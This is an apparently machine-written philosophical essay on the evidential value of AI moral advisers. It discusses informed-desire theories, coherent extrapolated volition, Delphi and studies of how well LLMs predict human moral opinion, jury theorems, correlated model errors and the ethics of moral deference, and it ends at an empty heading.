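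Yudkowsky suggests that the death wish may arise because people feel losses about twice as strongly as gains. An adviser who imagines giving up his splendid life for an ordinary one experiences the change as a huge loss. If he considered only how good the ordinary life would be, he could see that its pleasures are still pleasures. Railton asks the adviser what he would want in the actual person's place. This should also help, though Railton concedes that people may be psychologically unable to set their own situation aside completely.

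These objections do not cast doubt on the advice to Lonnie, because drinking clear fluids will not turn him into a different sort of person. They are more serious when a choice would greatly change what someone cares about, and there may then be no single correct answer for a predictor to find.

### Why idealize?

If desires make things good, it may seem odd to use improved desires instead of the ones people have. David Enoch's 2005 article "Why Idealize?" illustrates this problem with somebody who wants to know the time. She checks that her watch has a good battery because the time does not depend on what the watch reads. If the watch determined the time, she would have no such reason to check it. Enoch concludes that improving people's desires makes sense if desires are a way of detecting what is good, but not if they make it good.

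Sobel (2009) replies in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that information lets a person respond to what an option is really like. A man who has never tasted pineapple may not want any, although he would love it. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, we might have her clear her palate between samples, change the order of the flavours and hide their names. These precautions make sense even if her liking is all that makes one flavour the best for her.

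This answers Enoch well on information. It works less well for Smith's requirement that a fully rational person's desires be unified and coherent, because making desires more coherent need not reveal anything about the options. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, raises the related worry that Railton's account either lacks normative force or is circular. It would be circular, for example, if it counted Lonnie-Plus as fully rational only when he wanted what was good for Lonnie.

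If Enoch is right, a prediction of informed desires could still be useful as evidence of what is good, just as a reliable watch is evidence of the time. But an accurate prediction would no longer guarantee a true verdict, and we would need some reason to think that informed people want what is good.

### Would everyone's advisers agree?

Unlike Railton, Smith needs everyone's informed selves to want the same things. *The Moral Problem* claims that all possible fully rational agents would converge on the same desires, and that without this convergence nobody would have any reasons for action.

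Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, points out that rational people could surely go on disagreeing about chocolate and vanilla. Smith's answer was that a beer drinker can agree he would have a reason to go to the bar with the good wine if he preferred wine. Everyone could therefore want the same thing for a person with given tastes.

But not all preferences are tastes. Sobel borrows an example from Allan Gibbard, who dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he ever comes to like it. Gibbard's opposition to cruelty is instead an ideal, because he does not want to be cruel even if he comes to want to be. To converge in Smith's sense, rational agents would have to agree about which preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and then share all the same ideals. These would include personal ideals, such as always dressing well, which people often hold without thinking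 anyone else has to.

Smith's evidence for convergence was that moral argument tends to produce agreement. Sobel replies that agreement has often come from force, religious authority or a shared upbringing, so it is weak evidence that reasoning alone would bring people who started with very different values to agree. Sobel also finds it absurd that a person's reason to avoid pain should depend on whether every rational agent has the same desires.

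Smith now concedes that the original argument failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, a utilitarian and a contractualist, who each make their views coherent and find grounds to reject the other's premises. We can't say which is fully rational without already assuming something about what is desirable.

Smith's new argument starts from the idea that an ideal agent reliably does what she has most reason to do. Other people can prevent her from doing this, and so can her own earlier or later self. Smith argues that ideal agents would be most reliable if they all wanted to help one another keep their abilities to learn and to get what they want, and wanted not to interfere with one another's use of those abilities. In *The Ethics of Agency*, Smith (2025) derives two moral principles along these lines, which people have to weigh against each other.

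This would give a predictor a more definite target than the desires everyone would supposedly end up with. But it probably doesn't answer someone like the knave. Smith himself notes that we can also rank parasites by how well they live off their hosts. A tapeworm that does this badly is a poor parasite, but nothing follows about what it ought to want. The knave could similarly agree that he falls short as an agent and ask why that matters.

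If our better-informed selves would not all want the same things, a predictor could still report what Ines's informed self would want for her and what her father's informed self would want for him. If these reports conflicted, more accurate predictions would not settle what Ines ought to do.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm recommended theories of this family as a promising basis for giving advanced AI systems good goals. The best-known proposal is Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", from 2004. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes a superintelligence that would do what people would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast, considered all the arguments and understood themselves perfectly. It would act on these wishes only to the extent that most people would agree. For example, nearly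 everyone might agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips, but disagree about pizza toppings.

Yudkowsky explains the idea with the example of a man who is about to drink a glass of bleach. An accurate model of his behaviour would predict that he will drink it. If an AI system could separate what the man values from what he believes, it could replace his false belief with its own knowledge, run the model again, and find that he wants water. Yudkowsky adds that real human decisions are messy, and that extracting consistent values from them is hard.

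Yudkowsky's proposal is a method for finding out what to do rather than a definition of goodness, so he can accept Enoch's point about the watch. A superintelligence that followed the proposal would not be an unmoved system, because its conclusions about what people would want would guide its actions. But a system that only told people its conclusions would need to make the same predictions.

### What could train or check the predictor?

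Developers can't collect examples of what fully informed people want, because no one is fully informed. They would also have to decide what kind of improved person the system should make predictions about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) lists several proposals, including full information, faultless deliberation from a person's existing motives, and ideal virtue. If the standard is virtue, somebody must first decide who is virtuous enough to learn from.

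Railton suggests a partial source of evidence about what we would want if we had more information. Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse. Later he notices a sign for 7-Up, drinks several bottles because the taste is familiar, and wakes up feeling much better. After a few more trips he learns to want clear drinks when he is ill, though he may never understand why they help. Developers could train a predictor on many records of what people wanted, what they got and whether they wanted it again.

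Developers could also test predictions about small changes in belief. They might tell half of a group of dehydrated travellers what milk does to the stomach, then check whether the predictor had correctly forecast what each traveller would order. Railton suggests that we might extend such results step by step towards full information, if the order of the steps makes no difference. Developers could test that condition by giving people the same facts in different orders. If the order changed what people ended up wanting, that would support Sobel's worry about conflicting advice.

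In some cases the predictor could do without imagining an adviser. *Against utilitarianism*, a discussion of Sobel's 1994 article, suggests studying the facts that would shape an informed person's desires, such as what people enjoy and how their bodies work. Doctors already do this when they recommend fluids without asking what Lonnie-Plus would say.

All these methods become less reliable as the predictions get further from anything people have experienced. Railton warns that asking people to reflect on their desires can change those desires, and that a person may live a normal life without discovering some of his most important interests. A predictor could forecast thousands of small changes correctly and still be wrong about what somebody would want with full information, and no experiment could directly reveal the mistake.

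Moral questions are harder still, because Lonnie's own discomfort corrected his desires. A landlord who leaves a flat damp does not develop a cough as his tenants do, so years of records about what he wanted and how satisfied he was might never show a reason to change. Developers could learn more by having some landlords spend a winter in the damp flats they rent out. But if a landlord then wanted to repair only the flat he had slept in, the developers would still have to decide whether he needed more information or didn't care about his tenants.

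## What is a prediction of human moral opinion worth as moral evidence?

Nobody can collect the opinions of fully informed people, but developers can collect millions of ordinary opinions and train a system to predict more of them. Suppose Greta's mother left her the whole family house in a will she wrote during a quarrel with Greta's brother. Mother and son later made up, but she never changed the will. Greta asks a system whether it would be wrong to keep the whole house, and it answers that it would. Suppose also that this system only predicts what people would say, leaving aside whether language models do more than that. Its answer is then evidence of what people would say about Greta's case. How strongly it supports the conclusion that keeping the house would be wrong depends on how well the system predicts people's opinions and how often those opinions are right.

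### Delphi and its critics

The best-known predictor of this kind is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report training it on 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations, mostly from educated white Americans doing paid online work. Delphi's output depends on context. It labels killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. On examples outside its training data, it matched the workers' answers 92.8% of the time. GPT-4, which had no special training for the task, matched them 79.5% of the time.

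Delphi did less well when the public used it. The Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children as reasonable, $15,000 or $15 million as okay, and $15 billion as wasteful. Visitors easily got racist and pro-genocidal answers from it, and the website added a disclaimer within days.

Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a description of what some people think rather than a guide to what is right. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that a model that generates moral judgments cannot avoid creating and reinforcing norms. The objection seems fair, because Delphi gave answers such as "It's wrong" rather than "Most of our American workers would call it wrong".

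Jiang and colleagues also tested Delphi for bias. They combined 38 human rights with 213 descriptions of people to make statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers contradicted 1.3% of the statements overall, but about 6% of those about groups such as poor, homeless and wealthy people. To count these answers as errors, the researchers had to assume that everyone should have these rights. Measuring how well Delphi predicts people's answers could not have shown that these were errors, since those people might have given the same answers.

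### How well do newer systems predict people?

*Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 acts, from yelling at a waiter to saving someone from an oncoming car, correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. Ratings can correlate this highly and still differ a good deal, because a correlation shows only that they rise and fall together. In a comparison described in Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), ChatGPT's ratings also correlated highly with those of 940 people, but differed clearly from them in 52 of 60 situations. Gaps like these may not matter to Greta, because if people rate keeping the house at −2 and a system rates it at −3, both ratings class it as wrong.

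She should worry more about whether the system can handle an unfamiliar case. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 of the earlier scenarios and changed a few words in each. People strongly disapprove of someone who cuts off an elder's beard to shame him, but not of someone who does it to shave him. GPT-4o-mini rated both acts near the bottom of the scale. Four models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or above on the original scenarios, but only at 0.46 to 0.64 on the reworded ones. These models are several generations old, and current ones are unlikely to make this mistake. But the study shows why we can't infer a system's accuracy on new cases from its accuracy on well-known ones.

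Models are very good at predicting judgments about everyday manners. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4.5 to estimate how appropriate Americans would find 555 combinations of behaviour and place, such as crying on a bus. Its estimates were closer to the average rating than the answers of any of the 555 human participants. The comparison is a little unfair to the participants, who gave their own opinions, while the model was asked to estimate the average. Still, Greta would learn more about what Americans in general find appropriate by asking the model than by asking one of them.

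Greta's question is harder, because people may disagree about it. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 real dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. They asked each model about each dilemma as many times as people had answered it, then compared the shares of "acceptable" verdicts. When nearly all the people agreed, the models' answers were close to theirs. When people were about evenly divided, GPT models missed the human share by an average of 34 percentage points, which is the difference between a 50–50 split and an 84–16 split. A predictor may therefore give a false impression of consensus in divisive cases, which are the ones people are most likely to want advice about.

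### Whose opinions do systems predict badly?

An average can also hide which people a system gets wrong. Dillion and colleagues warned that most models failed to capture the views of Americans over 65 and the highly religious. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models rated violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely than people did, and violations of care and fairness more severely. If Greta's brother thinks keeping the house would be disloyal to the family, a model may underestimate how many people would agree with him.

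"Silicon sampling" means having a model answer a survey as many different imagined people. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites research in Singapore in which a model was more accurate about young, male, Chinese and Christian respondents, and much less accurate about Malays aged 35 to 44. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, show that a silicon sample can get the total for every question right and still include no one like some of the real respondents. It might have no counterpart for a devout woman who opposes abortion and wants much higher taxes on the rich. Under the main settings, all six models they tested covered real people less well than a simple program that drew each answer separately from the human totals.

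Models can also be out of date. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) compared four recent models with surveys of values in 40 countries. The models placed most countries fairly accurately, though four of the five worst errors were in East and Southeast Asia. But when the question named no year, their answers best matched surveys that were on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one. The models typically captured only about half to two-thirds of the change in countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction.

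### From opinion to truth

Let *a* be the probability that the system's verdict matches the majority's, and *m* the probability that the majority is right about questions of this kind. On a yes/no question, the system can be right in two ways. It can match a majority that is right, or it can fail to match a majority that is wrong. If the system mispredicts people equally often in both situations, the probability that its verdict is right is

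> *am* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *m*).

Suppose the system matches the majority on 95% of moral questions. If the majority is right on 80% of them, the system is right with probability 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77. If the majority is right on only 30%, the probability falls to 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.32.

| How often the system matches the majority | Majority right 80% of the time | Majority right 50% | Majority right 30% |
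|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 95% | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The same formula can be written as ½ + 2(*a* − ½)(*m* − ½). A more accurate predictor is therefore a better guide to morality when the majority is right more than half the time, but a worse one when the majority is usually wrong, because it reproduces more of the majority's mistakes.

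The assumption that errors are independent is probably false. Russo and colleagues found that models mispredict people more often on divisive questions, and the majority may also be less reliable on those. But this can't change the result much if *a* is high. If a system differs from the majority on only 5% of questions, its accuracy must be within five percentage points of the majority's, whichever questions those are.

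The value of *m* is much harder to determine. Researchers can measure *a* by asking people what they think, but to measure *m* they would already have to know the right answers. That value also depends on which questions we group together. A majority could be right on nearly every question about inheritance and wrong on nearly every question about animals.

### A predictor in South Carolina

In 1850, most free adults in South Carolina accepted slavery. A predictor trained on their opinions might have matched the majority 95% of the time. If the majority was right about one in ten yes/no questions concerning slavery, such as whether a master may sell a child away from her mother, the predictor would have answered about 14% of them correctly. A less accurate predictor that matched the majority only 60% of the time would have answered about 42% correctly, because on nine in ten questions a predictor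 could be right only by mispredicting the majority's opinion.

Enslaved people made up more than half of the state's population, so a poll of everyone might have condemned slavery. The predictor would have missed this because nobody had recorded the opinions of the enslaved. Singapore's Malays are not in that position, but it matters for any predictor whether it learned the opinions of the people a practice harms. Animals and people not yet born can't answer surveys.

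A system trained today would output that slavery is wrong, since almost everyone now thinks so. This doesn't tell us how it does on questions that most people still get wrong. If Greta knew which questions these were, she could believe the opposite of what the system predicted, and a more accurate system would then be more useful to her. But to know which questions these were, she would need a way of judging majority opinion that didn't depend on the system.

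Jiang and colleagues recognise this problem. They based Delphi on the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to look for patterns in many people's judgments about particular cases. Rawls later held that we must sometimes revise principles to fit common opinion and sometimes reject widely held beliefs that do not fit the requirements of justice. A pure predictor only fits common opinion. It could still have helped a South Carolinian willing to think about slavery if it had also predicted what abolitionists would say and why, even though few people around her agreed with them. Predicting what people would think if they were better informed might also help, but that is a different and much harder task.

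### When the crowd knows better

Greta's own judgment is not perfect either. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem about majority votes between two options. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent, the chance that the majority is right rises towards certainty as the group grows (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*). *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) reports that if 14 voters are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time, with ties settled by a coin toss. A system that matched this majority 95% of the time would be right about 89% of the time. If Greta is as reliable as one of the voters, she would do better to trust the prediction than her own first reaction.

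Greta's first reaction may depend on whether she is tired, or whether her brother has just been rude to her on the phone. Such influences differ from person to person, so they tend to cancel out in a large group. She also has a house to lose, and most of the people whose opinions the system learned from don't. Their view can therefore correct a bias peculiar to her, but not one she shares with them. If she asked whether it is wrong to eat pigs, most of those people would have the same interest in the answer as she does.

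The size of a majority is evidence too. In the example of the 14 voters, the majority in an 8–6 split has only a 0.845 probability of being right, whereas the majority in a 13–1 split would almost certainly be right. Greta might have thought that opinion on cases like hers was divided, because her two closest friends disagree. If the system predicts that nearly everyone would share the house, she has learned something, provided it hasn't exaggerated a narrow majority into a very large one, as the models in Russo and colleagues' study did.

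We can also calculate how far a prediction should change Greta's mind. Suppose that she is right about 70% of such questions, the system is right about 77% of them, and their errors are independent. If they agree, the probability that they are right is 0.89. If they disagree, the probability that Greta is right falls to 0.41, so she should be unsure and think again. The prediction is weaker evidence if she grew up with the same opinions as the people it describes, because she would share many of their errors, and it gives her no new evidence if she already knew what most people would say.

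Condorcet's theorem also works in reverse. If each of the 14 voters were right only 30% of the time, the majority would be right 6.2% of the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that there is a fundamental tension between the theorem's two premises, that voters err independently and that each is more likely to be right than wrong. Slavery suggests why. White South Carolinians heard the same sermons, read the same newspapers and profited from the same plantations, so their errors were not independent. If we hold those shared influences fixed, the remaining differences between people might well be independent, but given those influences, each person was more likely to be wrong about slavery than right.

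### Asking a thousand copies

Greta could put her question to a thousand copies of the system and take a vote. But the copies have learned the same things, and their answers differ only through randomness, so if one misjudges how people feel about old wills, the others probably do too. Dietrich and List make a similar point about human juries in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. Jurors' votes are independent only if nothing that comes between the facts of the case and the votes affects all the jurors at once. The evidence presented in court does affect them all, so if it is misleading, adding jurors won't help.

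Averaging more estimates soon stops helping much if their errors are correlated. If the errors of *n* estimates all have a correlation of *r* with one another, their average is as good as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.591 between the errors of different small models on rough numerical estimates. Thirty such estimates are therefore equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones, and even a million would be equivalent to fewer than 1.7. Copies of a single model would presumably do even worse.

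Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so we can't expect the problem to disappear as models improve. The studies of numbers and law concern questions with known answers, but Strimling and colleagues found shared errors about social norms too. Three of their four models greatly underestimated how appropriate people find reading in church, perhaps because people had hymn books in mind and the models' predictions didn't account for them.

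Even if Greta's predictors were perfectly independent, adding more would bring their majority verdict closer to what most people think, not to what is right. If people are right 80% of the time, adding predictors could raise her chance of a correct verdict from 0.77 to 0.80, but if people are right 30% of the time, it would lower that chance from 0.32 to 0.30.

### When people ask the predictor what to think

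Unlike a weather forecast, a prediction of moral opinion can change what it predicts. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* reports an early experiment on this. ChatGPT argued sometimes for and sometimes against sacrificing one person to save five, depending on how the researchers worded the question. They showed its advice to American participants and analysed the answers of the 767 who correctly recalled the advice and its source. The advice influenced their judgments, although ChatGPT had not argued consistently for either side.

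Suppose 60% of people think Greta ought to share the house. Each year, a quarter of the population asks a predictor about cases like hers and adopts the majority view it reports, while everyone else keeps their opinion. After one year, 70% think she ought to share, and after three years 83% do, although nobody has offered a new argument or noticed anything new about wills. The same would happen if the majority were wrong. The developers might think their system was improving, because models predict people best when people agree.

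The majority would become weaker evidence as it grew. If Greta's aunt, her lawyer and her best friend all tell her to share the house because they asked the same system, she has in effect heard from one adviser. People who consulted the predictor would also be slower to change their minds when they should. If its data on public opinion are five years old, it will keep reporting the old majority for some time after a new one has formed.

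Developers could reduce the problem by asking users for their own opinion before showing them the prediction, and training later versions only on those first answers. This would work for a while, but someone who asks about a will today may have taken the system's advice about a loan last year, and that advice may influence her first answer about the will.

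## Is it reasonable to defer to an adviser that does not care?

Leila's younger sister Noor left university in the spring and made Leila promise not to tell their parents. On Friday their father will sign for a loan to pay next year's fees. Leila asks an AI system whether it would be wrong to break her promise, and it answers that she ought to tell him. Suppose that the system is right about nine in ten family questions like this one, that Leila is right about seven in ten, and that she knows both figures. (In practice the figures would be very hard to find, since nobody can measure how often even the majority is right about moral questions.) Suppose also that the system is unmoved, so that calling an act wrong has never made the system less likely to do it. Does its indifference give Leila a reason not to believe its answer?

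### Google Maps and Google Morals

Many people would want Leila to work this out for herself, though they wouldn't mind her asking the same system for train times. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines an app that answers moral questions the way Google Maps gives directions. Nobody thinks less of a visitor to New York for following the map, but Howell thinks there is something wrong with getting moral beliefs from an app, even if they are true.

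Someone who uses the app in this way practises pure moral deference, which means accepting a moral claim because someone else asserts it, without grasping the reasons for it. If the system had told Leila only that her father could not cancel the loan after Friday, and she had concluded for herself that she should speak to him, she would have deferred about loans but not about morality. Howell finds deference most troubling when it leads a person to adopt a basic value she did not already hold.

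Sarah McGrath gave the problem its usual name in *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009). Her later version, as *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains it, targets moral realists, who think there are objective moral facts. It seems perfectly sensible for Luc to believe a geography expert who tells him that Tartu is in Estonia. If there are also moral facts that are hard to discover, some people should be better at discovering them, and it should be just as sensible to believe those people. But it seems odd for Luc to believe that eating meat is wrong only because someone told him so.

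*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests that we are suspicious of moral deference because we would be deferring to a peer, someone no better placed to know than we are. This may explain why we hesitate to take a friend's word on whether eating meat is wrong, but it can't explain what is odd about Leila's case, because she knows the system is right more often than she is.

### What would Leila be missing?

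One answer is that Leila would know what to do without understanding why. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, describes moral understanding as a set of abilities. A person with this understanding can follow an explanation of why an act is wrong, give one in her own words, and draw the right conclusion from the reasons, including in similar cases. If Leila has only the system's verdict, she may not know what to do if her father offers to pay Noor's rent instead. Hills also thinks an action has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives correct change just because someone told him to acts rightly, but his action lacks moral worth.

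Howell disagrees about moral worth. Once Leila has learned that she ought to tell her father, she can tell him because it is right rather than because the system said so. Howell thinks the real problem is with her character, and illustrates it with Urkel, who has mastered moral theory but has no moral intuitions, so he has to ask Google whether it is bad to cause unnecessary pain. Once he has the answer, he can explain its implications better than most of us, yet he still seems to lack something. A virtuous person's beliefs about suffering fit with her feelings and desires, but a belief from an app may not. Similarly, someone can learn from an expert that *Aida* is a great opera and have no desire to hear it.

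So a user who defers might be as unmoved as the system. Howell notes that this seems to presuppose externalism, although some internalists could make a similar point. Simple internalists would have to say that if Leila accepts the verdict but has no inclination to phone her father, she has not yet judged that she ought to. Hills replies to Howell that people who "just see" that something is right can also not care much about it, and that believing a reliable adviser may be a first step towards a more integrated view.

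These arguments suggest that it would be better for Leila to understand. But as *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) points out, they don't show that she should reject the answer in the meantime. Hills accepts that some people do better to follow instructions. A temperate person stops after one glass of wine, but someone who knows he never stops at one should not try to imitate her. Howell also thinks people should often defer, and finds fault with the person rather than the act.

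### The case for deferring

*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa 2012) argues that the standard examples are misleading. In one, Sam sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his expensive suit to save her. This is disturbing, but mainly because Sam doesn't already know the answer. It would be worse if he didn't ask. In one of Sliwa's own, more ordinary examples, Tom and Sara are planning a wedding and wonder whether it would be fair to ask his parents, who are richer than hers, to pay more. They have something to gain from thinking it fair, so they ask a friend whose judgment they trust. Nothing seems wrong with this, even if they simply take the friend's word.

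According to the summary *Moral Deference*, Enoch (2014) makes a stronger claim in *A defense of moral deference*: people are sometimes morally required to defer, because they have a duty, other things being equal, to minimise their risk of acting wrongly. If Leila's first thought was to keep the promise, and her errors are independent of the system's, the probability that the system is right is about 0.79. It would be hard to justify ignoring the system just so that the decision could be her own.

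Enoch's explanation of why deference still seems "fishy" resembles Smith's complaint about moral fetishism. The emotions that accompany moral judgments are usually about the good or bad thing itself, not about rightness as such. We want Leila to worry about her father's debt and her sister's confidence in her, not only about doing whatever turns out to be right. But she can worry about all of these, and that is probably why she asked the system. Hills and Howell give her good reasons to keep thinking after the system answers, but Sliwa and Enoch are right that she should meanwhile give the answer considerable weight.

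### A caring aunt

We can test whether the system's indifference matters by comparing the system with an aunt who is equally reliable and loves both sisters. If Leila takes her aunt's word without grasping the reasons, she understands no more than if she had taken the system's word.

Deferring also gives her no practice in making moral judgments. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, worry about "moral deskilling", the gradual loss of moral abilities that people stop using, much as drivers who always use GPS become worse at finding their way. They also report Iskra Fileva's argument that we owe it to our community to use our own moral reasoning, and that people who only defer free-ride on everyone else's. These are serious objections to deferring too often, but they apply equally to asking the aunt. An objection specific to unmoved advisers would have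 to rest on something that the aunt provides and the system does not.

### Relying without trusting

When Leila's aunt tells her to speak to her father, she gives Leila her word that this is what she thinks. If she has been careless, Leila can reproach her. Philosophers often distinguish trust from mere reliance in this way. If an alarm clock we rely on doesn't ring, we are annoyed, but if a friend who promised to wake us doesn't do it, the friend has let us down. An unmoved system cannot give the kind of assurance Leila's aunt gives. If simple internalism extends to advice, the system has no moral judgment to be sincere about. Externalists can allow that it might sincerely believe its verdict, but it still wouldn't mind misleading Leila.

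But Leila can have evidence without assurance. Howell imagines a future brain scanner that reveals what somebody thinks about a moral question. He argues that deference would seem wrong even with the scanner, so fear of deception can't be what makes it seem wrong. The example also shows that a moral opinion can be good evidence when nobody has vouched for it. If a scan revealed that her aunt thinks she should tell, Leila would have at least as much reason to believe she should as if her aunt had said so.

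Leila would have no one who owes her an explanation if the advice turns out badly. The company that made the system could partly make up for this by publishing the system's error rate and paying for harm caused by its mistakes. The company would then be vouching for the system's overall record, but not for its advice about Noor. So Leila can reasonably rely on the system, but should not trust it as she trusts her aunt.

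### Who notices the mistakes?

If the aunt's advice caused a rift in the family, she would worry about it, ask what had happened, and perhaps advise the next niece differently. The system has nothing at stake, so it has no motive to find out whether its advice was wrong.

But people often look for advisers who have nothing at stake. In another of Sliwa's examples, Susan's friends are playing pranks on a new girl, and Susan can't tell whether this is teasing or bullying. She knows she tends to make excuses for her friends, but if she tries to correct for this she may overreact to harmless jokes, so she asks someone else. For the same reason, a judge steps aside if her brother is suing someone in her court. Leila's aunt may be too fond of Noor to see how much the secret could hurt Noor's father, whereas the system has no such attachment.

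A good judge has nothing to gain from either verdict but cares about reaching the right one. An unmoved system might lack that concern as well as the bias. Lacking the concern is a real disadvantage, but other people can make up for it. Bathroom scales don't care whether they are accurate, but their owner can check them with a known weight. Moral verdicts are much harder to check, so the system's developers would need to care about getting them right, ask the people affected how things turned out, and take their complaints seriously. Advisers who care also have reasons to overlook their own mistakes. An aunt who once persuaded a niece to leave her husband may not want to hear that he was a good man.

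### When the case is new

A system might be reliable in familiar cases and fail in new ones. If McDowell is right that people need human concerns to see what matters, an indifferent adviser would be most likely to go wrong in the new cases. This is a worry about whether the system is as reliable as we have supposed. Leila's figures were for family questions like hers, and hers was a familiar one, since families have kept secrets about university for generations. If Noor had instead set up a program to phone their father every Sunday in her voice, and made Leila promise not to tell him, the same figures would be a much poorer guide.

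Caring does not guarantee that an adviser will handle new cases well, either. Hills describes Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism and racism. He recognises blatant cases but often misses subtle ones, even when women he knows point them out. Jones thinks he should take their word for it. Sliwa compares the kind of skill Peter lacks to reading X-rays, which doctors learn by looking at a great many. A system could have had far more practice than any person and still not have learned what to look for. Developers can partly check this by testing it on unfamiliar cases. Until they do, Leila should give its verdict less weight the more unusual her situation is.

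### Can an indifferent adviser inspire anyone?

Leila may accept that she ought to tell her father and still put off phoning him. Her aunt might get her to call, especially if Leila remembers that her aunt once had to make a similar call. An unmoved system can't set such an example because it doesn't act on its own verdicts.

An adviser that does not care may still inspire the person it advises, in Landes and colleagues' sense of the word. They contrast telling people something with getting them to see it for themselves. Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining, and she has to take his word for it, or he can point to the window so that she sees the rain herself. The person who inspires us doesn't even have to be serious. For example, Rahij always jokes that Sonja has messed up the statistics in her new paper, and one day the joke leads her to find a real mistake. So an AI system could help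 people see moral truths without believing or meaning anything it says.

Landes and colleagues therefore propose that developers design artificial moral advisers as "inspiration machines" rather than "authority machines". Where an authority machine would tell Leila to speak to her father, an inspiration machine might ask her what he would think if he learned next year that she had known all along. They favour Lara and Deckers's "Socratic" model, which questions users instead of directing them, and expect it to strengthen people's motivation to act morally as well as their understanding. This is plausible, because a person who pictures her father's disappointment may be more inclined to call him. But Landes and colleagues argue for this effect without testing it.

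The proposal reduces the need for deference but doesn't remove it. Sonja ignores Rahij's joke about her statistics but checks her work when Billy, who is trained in statistics, asks the same thing. An inspiration machine likewise needs enough credibility for people to take its questions seriously. Landes and colleagues also accept that our own patience and abilities limit what we can learn this way. If Leila is still unsure on Thursday night, withholding the verdict would be unhelpful. A better adviser would give her the verdict and the reasons for it, and invite her to argue. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that people can gain moral understanding from testimony that is cooperative in this way.

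The system can offer Leila examples by telling her about people who kept a secret too long or broke one in time. These may move her even if the system does not care about her, just as a novel can move its readers. Some people respond only to an example from someone they love, which is a reason for Leila to talk to her aunt as well, but it does not cast doubt on what the system told her.

### Letting the system decide

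Leila is asking for advice, and she will make the phone call herself. Semler is concerned with people who hand over the decision, and argues that this can be wrong even when the outputs are accurate. In Semler's example, an executive named Camilla has to dismiss one of two employees, one of whom is the correct choice, and her company lets her delegate the decision. She could flip a coin, which would obviously be wrong, or ask her assistant manager or an AI system. Semler stipulates that the assistant manager and the system would both pick the person Camilla would have picked, and could give good reasons. Semler still thinks Camilla acts wrongly if she uses the system.

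Dismissing someone ought to be a moral action, but an AI system that is not a moral agent can only produce behaviour. Suppose that Fabiana loses her job and thinks this was unjust. If a human assistant chose her for dismissal, she can accuse him of wronging her and demand an apology or compensation. An AI system can harm her but, like a gust of wind, it can't wrong her. Semler argues that being harmed without being wronged isn't necessarily better, because a right to a fair decision means little if nothing could count as violating it. Similarly, we accept the risk that people will break their promises to us because we value having promises.

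Fabiana could complain about Camilla instead. Semler answers that Camilla would be responsible for outsourcing the decision, not for firing Fabiana. This is the weakest step in the argument. A farmer who rigs up a gun to shoot burglars can't say that he is responsible only for installing it. Similarly, Camilla seems to have used the system to fire Fabiana, so Fabiana does have someone to accuse.

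Semler's other argument is that if everyone left all their moral decisions to accurate systems, there would be very little moral action left, and people would lose both their moral skills and an important way of engaging with one another. Semler therefore objects mainly to delegating difficult or high-stakes decisions, and accepts letting an AI calendar decide whom to meet first. Semler also allows delegation when the person affected agrees to it, and perhaps in tragic cases where every option is wrong in some way.

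Semler's objection in *Moral Agents Unlike Us* does not depend on whether the system is moved by its verdicts. Semler would object just as much to a system that acted on everything it called right but was not a moral agent. Semler also considers future systems that are competent moral agents but feel nothing. Even with these systems, Semler would sometimes prefer a human to decide, for example where the decision calls for a genuine relationship.

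### Who answers for a bad verdict?

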